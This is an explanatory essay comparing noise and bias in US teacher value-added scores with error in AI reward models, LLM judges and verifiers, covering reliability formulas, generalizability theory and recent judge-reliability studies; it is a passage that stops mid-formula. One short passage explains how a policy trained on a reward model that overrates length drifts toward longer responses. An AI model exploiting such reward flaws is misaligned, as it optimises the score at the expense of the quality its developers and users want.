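# Noise in reward models and in teacher value-added scores

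## What teacher value-added scores and reward models measure

A teacher value-added score estimates how much a teacher raised students' test results beyond what their earlier results and background predict. Tennessee was computing such scores by the 1990s, and after 2009 most American states added some measure of student growth to their teacher evaluations. A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes an AI system's response and returns a number representing its quality. AI developers fit reward models to the preferences of people or of another AI model, then train language models to write responses that earn high numbers.

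Nobody can directly observe a teacher's effectiveness or the quality of an answer. Both have to be inferred from something easier to record, such as a set of test papers or a choice between two answers, and the inference can be wrong. Education researchers have spent decades measuring these errors for teachers. Some of their findings ought to apply to reward models, but how much depends on which part of a school corresponds to which part of an AI system, and the obvious pairing is only sometimes right.

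### The value-added equation

Several different models go by the name "value-added". A common starting point is the "lagged-score" regression that Koedel, Mihaly and Rockoff (2015), in *Value-Added Modeling*, a review of the economics literature, set out. In slightly simplified notation it reads

$$Y_{it} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{i,t-1} + \beta_2 X_{it} + \beta_3 S_{it} + \theta_j + \varepsilon_{it}$$

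where *i* is a student, *t* a year, and *j* the teacher who taught that student that year. Suppose the teacher has a fifth-grade class of 25, and that the state reports scores in standard deviations above or below the state average.

$Y_{it}$ is a student's score at the end of fifth grade and $Y_{i,t-1}$ the same student's score a year earlier. The earlier score is there as a rough summary of everything that has already happened to the child, previous teachers and home life included. Its coefficient, $\beta_1$, usually comes out between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, a student who stood half a standard deviation above average in fourth grade should stand about 0.35 above it in fifth. (Fixing $\beta_1$ at exactly 1 gives a "gain-score" model, in which the outcome is simply the rise from one test to the next.)

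$X_{it}$ holds the student information in the district's records, typically race, gender, eligibility for subsidised lunches, language and special-education status, changes of school, and sometimes the parents' education. $S_{it}$ holds facts about the school and classroom, often class averages of the same variables, so that the regression compares a teacher who has many struggling readers with teachers of similar classes. The constant $\beta_0$ only sets the baseline.

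The next term, $\theta_j$, is the teacher effect, or value-added score, which is the same for all 25 students. The error term, $\varepsilon_{it}$, contains whatever remains, such as the effects of a head cold on test day, lucky guesses, or a private tutor the district doesn't know about.

A two-step version of the calculation shows the role of the class more clearly. The analyst first predicts every student's score from everything except the teacher, then averages the prediction errors within each class. If the prediction for one girl is 0.30 and she scores 0.45, she contributes +0.15. The average of the class's 25 contributions, say +0.10, is the teacher's score. The choice between one step and two matters a little. If stronger teachers tend to teach better-off students, the two-step version can attribute some of the teachers' skill to the students' background, while the one-step version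 can correct for background too weakly.

A teacher's value-added score is also relative. A score of +0.10 means the class did better than the model predicts for similar students with an average teacher. If every teacher in the state improved by the same amount in the same year, no one's score would change.

Koedel and colleagues split the error in a teacher's estimate into parts, assuming for simplicity that each student has one teacher and one school. For a class of 25 it is

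$$\text{error}_j = \lambda_s + \frac{1}{25}\sum_{i=1}^{25}\gamma_i + \frac{1}{25}\sum_{i=1}^{25}e_{it}$$

Here $\lambda_s$ and $\gamma_i$ are influences that the controls miss, the first from the school and the second from a student's lasting traits, and $e_{it}$ is one student's luck in one year. Luck averages out, though slowly. If students' luck is independent, its average over a class of 25 has a fifth of the spread of a single student's luck, and a child who scores one standard deviation below her usual level lowers her teacher's score by 0.04 standard deviations. The school's influence is the same for all 25 students, so averaging over the class doesn't reduce it. Students' lasting traits average out if children are assigned to classrooms haphazardly, but not if a principal keeps sending the most motivated ones to the same teacher. Koedel and colleagues treat it as established that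 assignment is not random, even within schools. Economists dispute how much of the resulting differences between classes the controls absorb.

### How the scores entered personnel decisions

The statistician William Sanders developed the best-known early version of value-added scores in Tennessee, which later paid more to teachers with high scores, according to *The sizzle and fizzle of teacher evaluation in the United States* (2023). The national push came in 2009 with Race to the Top, a federal competition in which states bid for a share of $4.35 billion. The rules favoured states that evaluated teachers "in significant part" on student growth and used the ratings in personnel decisions. From 2011 the Obama administration attached similar conditions to waivers from No Child Left Behind, the 2001 law on school accountability.

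The number of states requiring objective measures of student achievement in teacher evaluations rose from 15 in 2009 to 43 in 2015, according to Education Next's *The Teacher Evaluation Revamp, In Hindsight* (2017), by someone who had worked on the policy inside the administration. Over the same years, the number requiring districts to weigh evaluations in tenure decisions rose from none to 23.

The scores became contentious for both statistical and political reasons. Koedel and colleagues name the two most prominent complaints among researchers, that the estimates may be biased and that they seem too unstable for high-stakes decisions. Teachers had other complaints. Standardised tests cover mainly reading and mathematics in grades 3 to 8, so districts had to devise new before-and-after tests for other subjects and grades, and a value-added score alone doesn't show a teacher what to do differently.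 The new evaluations also arrived together with new academic standards and harder tests. In New York, a fifth of students skipped the state tests in 2015. In a national survey, parents who had opted out gave the use of test scores to evaluate teachers as one of their top two reasons. In some places teachers went to court. Dismissals were rare, though. Education Next reports that New Jersey removed 23 of its more than 100,000 teachers for poor performance between 2012 and 2014.

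Congress ended federal oversight of teacher evaluation in 2015. The evidence on whether teacher evaluation reforms helped students is mixed. *Why Does Education Policy so Frequently Disappoint?* (Wyckoff, 2026) reports real gains in four cities but little or none across 44 state systems.

As of 2026, NCTQ's *Teacher Evaluation* page lists 21 states, plus the District of Columbia, that do not require student growth in teacher evaluations. The other 29 do, but "growth" is a broader term than value-added. Education Week (2019) reported that districts could meet such requirements with their own assessments, portfolios of student work, or learning goals set for the class, though the resulting ratings were no longer reliably comparable across districts. So a regression like the one above probably affects teachers' careers in well under 29 states. In *Student Growth Models*, a survey of the 50 states,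 Mills (2025) still found value-added models among the methods frequently used to judge schools and teachers.

Of the states described here, New York has moved furthest from the 2009 model and Tennessee has stayed closest to it. The New York State Senate announced that under a 2024 bill, districts need not consider test scores and ratings no longer count toward tenure. Districts have eight years to negotiate replacements for their rating systems. *The Lasting Benefits of Tougher Tenure Rules* (Taylor, 2026) describes a system in Tennessee that rates teachers every year on several measures, including a value-added estimate, and grants tenure after five years only to those rated above expectations in the last two. Tennessee also grades whole districts on growth. Hatch (2026) reported in *MSCS earns lowest state growth score in four years* that Memphis-Shelby County received the lowest possible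 rating in November 2026, for the first time in four years.

### Reward models, judges and verifiers

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing, and then to imitate good answers that people have written. Neither stage teaches it much about which of two passable answers a person would prefer. Developers therefore ask people to compare answers, because for qualities like tone or safety, people find this much easier than writing an ideal answer (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

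Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such comparisons. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that this was true at its last update, and suggests checking a recent source. The user prefers the second answer, which is longer, more current and more cautious. The recorded choice doesn't show which of these qualities the user cared about. Someone fitting a reward model to the data can tell them apart only if other comparisons separate them.

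The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 for ranking from paired comparisons. Write *x* for the prompt, $y_w$ for the response the person preferred, $y_l$ for the other, and *r* for the unknown quality score. Then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the two responses have equal scores, each wins half the time. A lead of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The model therefore allows for annotators sometimes choosing the worse answer.

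To build a reward model, developers usually take a trained language model and replace the layer that outputs words with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every response's score would fit the data equally well. A reward of 3.2 therefore has meaning only relative to other responses' rewards, much as a value-added score has meaning only relative to the other teachers in the comparison.

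The formula also assumes that each response has one score, the same for every annotator, but in practice annotators differ in expertise, attention and values. Liu and colleagues describe extensions that add a reliability parameter for each annotator, or a separate reward for each kind of person. These extensions leave open whose preferences the score should represent.

A judge also scores responses, but it is an ordinary language model prompted to grade them, often against a written rubric, and it needs no comparison data of its own. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) tested several models by giving them the instructions that human annotators had followed and asking them whether an article supported a given summary. The best model matched the human verdict about 74% of the time. A small model trained specifically on such verdicts tracked them more closely than any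 of the judges.

A verifier is any automatic check that marks a response right or wrong. It might compare a final number with a math problem's known answer, or run a program against unit tests. A judge asked for a yes or no can also serve as a verifier. Answer matchers and unit tests are appealing because they need no model of human taste, but they apply only where somebody can write the check, and the check can still be wrong.

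All of these scores have the same main uses. In training, the language model (the "policy", in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning) writes responses, the scorer grades them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely in future. Developers rarely maximise the score alone. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

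in which $\pi$ is the policy and the second term is a penalty, of strength $\tau$, for drifting away from a reference model, typically the policy as it was before this stage. The penalty is there partly because everyone expects the reward to be imperfect. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. The Bradley-Terry assumption is still there, though, and so is a reward, which an analyst can recover from how much more likely a response has become than it was under the reference model.

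Developers can also use the same reward model to choose a response without training the policy. In best-of-*n*, the policy generates *n* responses to one prompt and the user receives the one with the highest score. Developers also rank whole models, either by averaging the scores of each model's responses over a set of prompts or by fitting one Bradley-Terry score per model to people's votes between models.

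### What corresponds to what

Treating the reward model as the test and the AI system as the teacher works for ranking but not for training.

| | Teacher value-added | Ranking models | Training a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets a score | A teacher | A model | A single response |
| What the score averages over | The students in the class | The prompts in the test set | Nothing |
| Where the raw marks come from | A standardised test | A judge, verifier, reward model or human vote | A reward model, judge or verifier |
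| Allowance for difficulty | Earlier scores and background | The same prompts for every model | The reward the policy would usually earn on that prompt |

When developers rank models, the model corresponds to the teacher and the prompts correspond to the students. A model's average over 25 prompts is noisy for the same reason as a teacher's average over 25 children, since a different 25 would have produced a different average. Models are easier to compare than teachers for two reasons. A developer can add prompts until the average is stable, whereas a fifth-grade teacher gets one class a year. A developer can also give every model identical prompts, while value-added scores require a regression because no two teachers teach the same children in the same year.

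In training, by contrast, a reward model scores one response to one prompt, so there is no class to average over before the score is used. A school would be doing something similar if it paid a teacher a bonus after each answer a child gave in class. Liu and colleagues make the same distinction in statistical terms, between classical ranking models, which estimate fixed scores for a fixed collection of items, and a reward model, which has to score responses that did not exist when developers fitted the model.

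Part of the value-added equation has a counterpart in training with reward models. Proximal policy optimisation, a widely used training algorithm, uses a second model to predict how much reward the policy should expect from a given prompt, and credits a response with its reward minus that prediction. Value-added models similarly subtract a student's predicted score from the actual one. The subtraction stops the policy from getting credit for easy prompts, but it doesn't correct errors in the response's own score.

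That error also differs from the error caused by a child's bad day. A fixed reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so its error on that response never changes, although a judge that samples its verdicts can vary between runs. Errors therefore cancel over a training run only to the extent that they are unrelated across the thousands of responses the policy writes. If the reward model overrates length, its errors are related, and the updates together push the policy toward longer responses.

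### Testing the assumptions

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) connects the two fields most directly. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many computational systems try to measure things nobody can observe, and that developers should treat these systems as social scientists treat a questionnaire or an exam. The analyst writes down the "measurement model", the equations that link the hidden quantity to the data, then lists and tests its assumptions before anyone uses the numbers. One of their main examples is EVAAS, a commercial value-added system from the software company SAS that many American school districts have used.

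EVAAS contains more than one model. The one that Jacobs and Wallach examine is for subjects with tests in consecutive grades. Stripped of most of its subscripts, it is

$$y_i = \mu + \sum_{t} w_{it}\,\tau_{it}, \qquad \hat{y}_i = y_i + \epsilon_i$$

A student's underlying score $y_i$ is the state or district average $\mu$ plus the effects $\tau_{it}$ of every teacher $t$ the student has had in the subject so far. Each effect is weighted by the share $w_{it}$ of teaching time that teacher provided. The recorded score $\hat{y}_i$ is $y_i$ plus random error. A teacher's effectiveness is the district average plus the teacher's effects on all of their students.

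Writing the model out makes its assumptions explicit and open to dispute. It assumes that test scores fully capture teacher effectiveness, that a student's score depends only on current and past teachers, and that those teachers' effects add up. It also assumes that a teacher may be good in one subject and poor in another. Unlike the lagged-score equation, it has no terms for a student's background or the classroom, because the student's earlier scores must account for both.

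Jacobs and Wallach group the tests of such assumptions into reliability and validity. Reliability is whether similar inputs give similar outputs. As evidence, they cite Tim Clifford, a New York City teacher with 26 years' experience, who scored 6 out of 100 on a value-added model one year and 96 the next. Validity is whether the number means what its users think it means, and they divide it into seven aspects. One is whether the score agrees with other measures of the same thing, and they cite Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher with a low score and excellent reviews from her principal and her students' parents. Another is the consequences of using the score, such as teachers narrowing their lessons to the test.

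The two teachers' cases are weak evidence about value-added scores in general. Both come from *Weapons of Math Destruction*, for which Cathy O'Neil had every reason to pick striking cases, and neither shows how common such swings are. Jacobs and Wallach also read Clifford's jump as a sign that the model may be measuring the wrong thing. They may be right, but an average over one class would vary somewhat even if test scores were a perfect definition of good teaching, so instability alone cannot settle whether the definition is at fault.

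The same measurement method applies to reward models with little change. The hidden quantity is the quality of a response, the data are people's choices, and the Bradley-Terry formula is the measurement model. Its assumptions can be tested in the same way. If two groups of annotators reliably prefer different answers to the same prompt, the assumption of a single shared score is wrong, even if that score predicts the average choice well.

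Few researchers have worked on both teacher value-added scores and reward models, and the two fields have mostly studied their types of error separately. Even within AI, Gehrmann found that fewer than 10% of citations crossed between work on reward models and work on evaluation metrics, the automatic scores that researchers use to grade generated text. The sample included up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025. This separation can lead researchers to overlook useful methods. On a benchmark that asked which of two translations people had rated higher, a small translation metric from 2022 beat GPT-4o when the output was German or Chinese, though it lost when the output was English. The benchmark's designers had not tried any translation metrics and had concluded from the large models' struggles that the task called for more sophisticated methods.

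## How much of a score is random error

Tim Clifford's jump from 6 to 96 shows that a value-added score can move a great deal in a year, but not how much scores usually move. Statisticians describe the usual movement with a quantity called reliability. They treat an observed score *X* as a true score *T* plus an error *E* that is unrelated to it, so that the variances add, and define

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(T)+\operatorname{Var}(E)}$$

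Reliability runs from 0, when all the differences between scores are noise, to 1, when they are all real. If everyone were measured twice, with fresh errors the second time, the correlation between the two sets of scores would equal the reliability, because the sets would have only *T* in common.

### A teacher's score in numbers

For a teacher, *T* is the lasting effect on students' scores, and the error has at least two sources. One is the luck of individual students, which averages out over a class of *J*. The other affects the whole class at once, such as flu in the week of the test or one very disruptive child. A bigger class does nothing about a shock of that kind, but another year does, because it brings a new class. With *n* years of data,

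$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_C^2 + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{J}\right)}$$

where $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of true teacher effects, $\sigma_C^2$ that of classroom shocks and $\sigma_S^2$ that of students' luck.

Suppose that, in standard deviations of student scores, true teacher effects have a spread of 0.15, classroom shocks 0.10 and students' luck 0.50. The variances are the squares, 0.0225, 0.01 and 0.25. For one class of 25,

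$$\frac{0.0225}{0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.25/25} = \frac{0.0225}{0.0425} \approx 0.53$$

With three years of data, the error variance falls from 0.02 to about 0.0067, and the reliability rises to 0.77.

At a reliability of 0.53, the error in a teacher's score has a standard deviation of 0.14, almost as large as the standard deviation of the real differences between teachers. If the errors follow a bell curve, a teacher who is truly one standard deviation better than average will score below average about one year in seven. With a three-year average, that happens about one time in thirty.

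Adding students helps less than adding years. Doubling the class to 50 raises the one-year figure only to 0.60, and even an infinitely large class would raise it only to 0.69, because the classroom shock would remain. A second year with another 25 students also gives 0.69.

Reliability depends on how much the teachers in a group truly differ, as well as on how precisely each one is measured. In a school where the true spread was 0.075 instead of 0.15, the one-year reliability would be 0.22, even though each teacher's score would be exactly as precise as before.

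### Why scores change from year to year

Nobody can observe the true spread of teacher effects, so researchers usually correlate the same teachers' scores in adjacent years. In the studies that Koedel and colleagues reviewed, these correlations run from 0.18 to 0.64. Much of the variation comes from the choice of model. Regressions like the lagged-score equation gave 0.47 to 0.64, and the example's 0.53 is in that range. Models that compare teachers only with colleagues at the same school gave 0.18 to 0.33, and one that relied on comparing teachers who had shared students gave 0.29.

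These narrower comparisons use less of the data, which makes the estimates noisier, but they may also remove some stable error. If a school's influence recurs every year and the model wrongly attributes it to the teacher, the year-to-year correlation rises. A high correlation is therefore evidence that a score is repeatable, but not necessarily that it is accurate.

Koedel and colleagues note that value-added scores are about as stable as performance measures for salespeople, securities analysts, sewing-machine operators and baseball players.

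A year-to-year correlation also understates how useful a score is for some decisions. A principal deciding on tenure wants to know how a teacher will do over a career, and next year's score is a noisy measure of that. Koedel and colleagues cite work by Staiger and Kane showing that a single year's score correlates significantly better with career performance than with the next year's score. This is because a career average contains much less noise than a single year's score. In the example, one year's score correlates 0.53 with another year's, 0.70 with the average of ten other years, and 0.73 (the square root of 0.53) with the true effect.

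All of this assumes that a teacher's true effect stays the same, but it changes slightly. Setting bias aside, Koedel and colleagues split a score into lasting quality, real quality that doesn't last, and estimation error. Ordinary data cannot separate the last two. Suppose a teacher's score jumps one year. She may have got on unusually well with that class, or the class may have had bad luck on the previous year's test, so that its gains looked large when its scores returned to normal. Either way, her high score would be followed by an ordinary one. To tell the two explanations apart, a district would need something like several tests of the same material on different days.

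The classroom shock of 0.01 in the example could therefore be partly good or bad teaching. This makes no difference when predicting a teacher's performance over a career, but it matters for a bonus that rewards last year's work, because some of the "noise" would be the work the bonus is meant to reward. Koedel and colleagues report that using more than three years of data added little to predictions of future performance, partly because teachers' performance slowly changes, which makes old data less useful.

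### Different days and different questions

How reliable a test looks depends on what changes between one measurement and the next. Test publishers usually split the questions from a single sitting into two parts and check whether students who do well on one part also do well on the other. This method detects random error from the choice of questions, but not from something like a headache, which lowers a student's marks on both parts.

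Boyd, Lankford and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring Test Measurement Error*, used the correlations between the same students' scores in successive grades to estimate test error, including error from temporary causes such as headaches, without giving anyone the same test twice. In the simplest case, a child's knowledge in each grade depends on their knowledge in the grade before plus some unrelated new learning. Error in the fourth-grade test then weakens its correlations with the third- and fifth-grade tests, but doesn't affect the correlation between those two. Multiplying the two weakened correlations and dividing by the unaffected one gives the reliability of the fourth-grade test. Using a more general version of this method, they estimated that the total error in New York City's mathematics and English tests was more than twice what the publisher had reported.

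Their framework was generalizability theory, which treats each condition of measurement that could have been different as a "facet". The analyst estimates how much variance each facet contributes, alone and in combination with others, and then decides which facets should vary in a fair repetition of the measurement. For a school test, the facets might be the questions and the day it is given.

Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues (2025), in *Item-Level Heterogeneity in Value Added Models*, applied the theory to the questions behind value-added scores. A teacher may be better at teaching proportions than geometry, and will then look better on a test that happens to have more questions on proportions. Standard value-added models start from each student's total, so this difference is invisible to them. Gilbert and colleagues modelled every answer separately and added a teacher-by-item term, the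 extra effect a teacher has on one question beyond the average effect on all of them. Reliability becomes

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_\nu^2}{I} + \dfrac{\sigma_\theta^2}{J} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{IJ}}$$

Here $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance of teachers' average effects, $\sigma_\nu^2$ is the teacher-by-item variance, $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the variance between students, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the residual variance in a single answer. *I* is the number of questions and *J* is the number of students. Question difficulty doesn't appear because it affects every teacher's students equally.

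Adding students shrinks the last two terms but not $\sigma_\nu^2/I$, which only more questions can reduce. Suppose the teacher-by-item variance in the running example were 0.09. The one-year reliability would fall from 0.53 to 0.44 on a 10-question test and to 0.50 on a 40-question test. A standard model would count the teacher-by-item variance as real differences between teachers and give reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.55 instead.

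In 16 sets of test results from eight American studies, Gilbert and colleagues found that standard models overstated reliability by 0.09 on average and the spread of effects by 12%. A few short or uneven tests account for much of this. The median overstatement of reliability was 0.04, and five of the 16 were off by 0.10 or more. In 13 of the 16, the unit was a school, not a class. The results are good evidence that the problem is real, but only a rough guide to its size for individual teachers on a long state test.

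Whether the teacher-by-item term counts as error depends on how the score is used. The standard figure would be correct for a district that cared only about those particular questions, but most districts care about mathematics as a whole, and the questions are a sample of it. Replacing the whole test is a bigger change of the same kind as replacing individual questions.

### A reliability figure that describes the answers

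Evaluators of AI judges have begun to borrow these statistics. When a judge marks responses against a checklist, the result is a grid of yes-or-no verdicts, much like a class's marks on a test. A common statistic for such grids is the Kuder-Richardson coefficient, KR-20. It measures internal consistency, and it needs only one round of marking and no answer key:

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

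*K* is the number of checklist items, $p_j$ is the share of responses marked "yes" on item *j*, and $s^2$ is the variance of the total marks. If responses that satisfy one item tend to satisfy the others, the total marks vary more and the coefficient rises.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested whether this number measures the judge. Zhu built 210 short answers to 15 science questions from prewritten sentences, so Zhu knew which of ten checklist items each answer satisfied. Zhu replaced many of the missing items with decoy sentences on the same topic. Claude Haiku 4.5 then marked the answers and returned usable verdicts on 180 of them. It got 4.72% of the individual verdicts wrong, almost always by crediting an item that was missing.

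KR-20 was 0.522 on the judge's verdicts and 0.523 on the error-free verdicts. It therefore does not measure the judge's reliability here, because a perfect marker would get almost the same value.

The KR-20 formula has terms for the answers and the checklist items but none for the judge. Zhu simulated other sets of answers while holding the judge's error rate at 4.72%. KR-20 averaged 0.01 when the answers were all about equally good and 0.68 when they ranged from very poor to very good. Low variation also explains the low reliability at the school with similar teachers. Judges of different quality can also get the same KR-20. Simulated judges with error rates of 10% and 20% both got about 0.45, because the worse one had marked a more varied set of answers.

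The close match between 0.522 and 0.523 was partly luck. If the judge's mistakes had been scattered at random, KR-20 would have dropped to about 0.47, but they were clustered. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 mistakes, and mistakes also clustered within responses. When a judge wrongly credits several items in the same response, that response looks consistently good, which pushes the coefficient back up.

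Two other borrowed statistics failed the same check. With the pass mark set between four and seven of the ten items, the judge's pass-or-fail decisions were right 90% to 96% of the time. The "dependability index" was only 0.54 to 0.68 even for error-free verdicts, because it is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, not a probability of being right. The Livingston-Lewis estimate of accuracy was 0.75 to 0.85 for the same error-free verdicts, because it treats the checklist as a sample from a longer one and so counts the choice of items as error even when the marking is perfect.

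The experiment was small and used only one judge, and counting the 30 unusable outputs as wrong would raise the error rate to as much as 18.3%. But the argument doesn't depend on those numbers, because a larger sample wouldn't add the term missing from the formula. Zhu recommends computing any such coefficient on correct verdicts as well, and reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects.

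### Varying the judge

Evaluators who have no correct verdicts to compare against can still learn about a judge's error by running the judge again, rewording its instructions, or replacing it with another model. Several studies have used these methods, and each method exposes a different part of the error.

The easiest way to measure random error is to run the judge again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored responses to 29 questions 50 times each. Differences between questions made up 55.3% of the variance in scores, and differences between repeats of the same question made up the other 44.7%. The reliability of a single score was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini.

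Developers can avoid much of this noise by lowering a model's "temperature", which controls how much chance enters into its choice of words. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, traced between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeated scores to the temperature the researchers had chosen. At temperature zero, one judge gave identical scores every time. But the judges' harshness or leniency hardly changed with temperature, and the audit concluded that repeating the scoring makes an estimate more precise without removing its bias.

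For *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025), 30 learners of Chinese each wrote two stories and two emails. Two trained people and seven AI models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored all 120 pieces. The variances that affect the ranking of students were as follows.

| Source of variance | People, stories | People, emails | AI, stories | AI, emails |
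|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.286 | 0.504 | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| Student by task | 0.093 | 0.297 | 0.130 | 0.433 |
| Student by rater | 0.059 | 0.054 | 0.094 | 0.021 |
| Student by task by rater, and remainder | 0.068 | 0.088 | 0.311 | 0.396 |
| Reliability with one rater and one task | 0.566 | 0.535 | 0.392 | 0.289 |

Each reliability is the first number in the column divided by the sum of the first four. The student-by-task row reflects that some students wrote one email better than the other. It is the counterpart of Gilbert and colleagues' teacher-by-item term. If the evaluator cares only about that one email, the row counts as signal, and the AI figure for emails rises from 0.29 to 0.65. The usual statistic for agreement between raters corresponds to the higher figure, so it can overstate the reliability of any scorer whose users want to know how well a student writes in general.

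The AI raters' particular weakness, shown in the fourth row, was that they disagreed about which students had done better on which task. A simple correction for harsh or lenient models could not remove this disagreement. With two raters and two tasks of each type, reliability was 0.81 for people and 0.71 for AI. All seven models are now old, and newer ones may agree more closely.

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, tested AI judges against teachers' value-added scores. Sixteen models rated the teaching in transcripts of fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons. Hardy and Kim then calculated the sources of variation in the squared gap between each rating and the teacher's value-added score. The choice of model accounted for 7%, the prompt for 2%, and the pairing of model and prompt for another 2%. Larger shares came from combinations that involved the particular lesson: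 19% for model, rubric item and lesson together, 14% for model, prompt and lesson, and 24% for the unexplained remainder.

If these figures are right, a school would gain little by searching for a better model or prompt, because a change that helped with one lesson would tend to hurt with another. The estimate for prompts is very uncertain, however, with a plausible range from 0 to 58%. Value-added scores are also noisy, as the worked example showed, so even a perfect judge of teaching would not have matched them exactly.

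Item response theory, another tool from educational testing, offers a different way to separate the wording of a prompt from the quality of a response. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, gave seven judges the same material under an original prompt and three trivially altered versions, with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. They modelled the chance that response *j* gets a rating of at least *k* under prompt *p* as

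$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k \mid \theta_j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j-\beta_{pk})}}$$

A response's quality $\theta_j$ is the same under every prompt. Each prompt has its own thresholds $\beta_{pk}$, which measure how harsh it makes the judge, and its own $\alpha_p$, which measures how sharply the ratings separate good responses from bad. Choi and colleagues used the fitted model to compute a reliability for each judge on each criterion, and they took values below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. The reliabilities ranged from 0.34 to 0.96, and no judge was acceptable on every criterion.

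Zhu objects that this reliability, like KR-20, depends on how much the responses differ, and Choi and colleagues' own results support the objection. All seven judges had reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53 on the yes-or-no question of whether a chat reply was understandable. The question or the replies were more likely at fault than the judges, since all seven did better on other criteria. On how natural a reply sounded, GPT-4o's reliability rose from 0.57 to 0.95 when the researchers replaced a three-point scale with a five-point one. High reliabilities could also mislead. The judges had reliabilities of 0.80 to 0.96 when grading images, yet their grades were highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt and had almost no correlation with people's grades.

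Generalizability theory can also help an evaluator decide what to spend money on. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, gives the error that remains in a response's rank after averaging over $n_q$ prompts, $n_m$ models and $n_r$ runs of each combination:

$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{pq}}{n_q} + \frac{\sigma^2_{pm}}{n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{pqm}}{n_q n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{r}}{n_q n_m n_r}$$

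The first two terms measure how much the ranking of responses changes with the prompt and with the model. The third measures how much it changes with particular pairings of prompt and model, and the last measures variation between runs. Extra runs reduce only the last term. In Kishore's worked example, repeated runs of one judge agreed at 0.93, but the reliability of one run was 0.74 when other prompts and models were treated as equally acceptable. Five runs raised it to 0.78, while four runs spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. Kishore simulated these ratings, so the figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not findings about real judges. All the models in the simulation also shared a preference for long answers, which made reliability look better because a shared preference is indistinguishable from quality in the formula.

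### Right once and right every time

The difference between errors that repeat and errors that don't also matters when the thing scored is an AI model. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in 136 families of four close variants. Every model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their chance of answering all four variants correctly four times each, 16 right answers in all, averaged 85.8%. (Kelly and colleagues call this "reliability" too, but it is a success rate and not a share of variance.)

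Small differences between models on a single try became large when a model had to get all 16 tries right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on getting all 16 right.

GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors had been independent, it would have got all 16 answers right in about 70% of families. It did so in 92.4%, because its errors fell on the same few questions. It was right at least once in four tries on 97.9% of questions and right all four times on 97.5%, so asking again would hardly ever have changed the result. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was much less consistent, getting 83.6% of questions right at least once and 52.6% right all four times. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it got right only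 sometimes.

Failures that repeat on one question often don't extend to its close variants. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions. Like the teacher-by-item term, this variation can be averaged out by adding questions but not by rerunning the same one. Failure rates would be lower on ordinary questions, since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Different models also tended to fail on the same variant. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, while the other three questions together caused few failures.

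## Scores that change with the test, the model or the training run

Adding students, questions or repeat runs reduces random error because independent errors tend to average out. It does not remove the effect of a choice that stays fixed across the data, such as which test a district uses, which controls go into the regression, or how a developer configures an answer checker. The same teachers or responses might have scored differently under another choice, and collecting more data under the first choice would not reveal the difference.

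### Three reading tests in one district

In *Different Tests, Different Answers*, Papay (2011) calculated value-added scores for teachers in a large urban district from three separate reading tests. The rank correlations between the tests' scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.58. The tests differed somewhat in content, scaling and which students took them, but these differences did not explain the disagreement. Measurement error and the timing of the tests explained much more of it. Timing matters because a spring-to-spring gain includes the summer before the teacher met the class, while an autumn-to-autumn gain includes the summer after the school year.

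Correlations this low look damning, but noise alone lowers them. If the errors on two tests are unrelated, then

$$\operatorname{corr}(X_1,X_2)=\operatorname{corr}(T_1,T_2)\,\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

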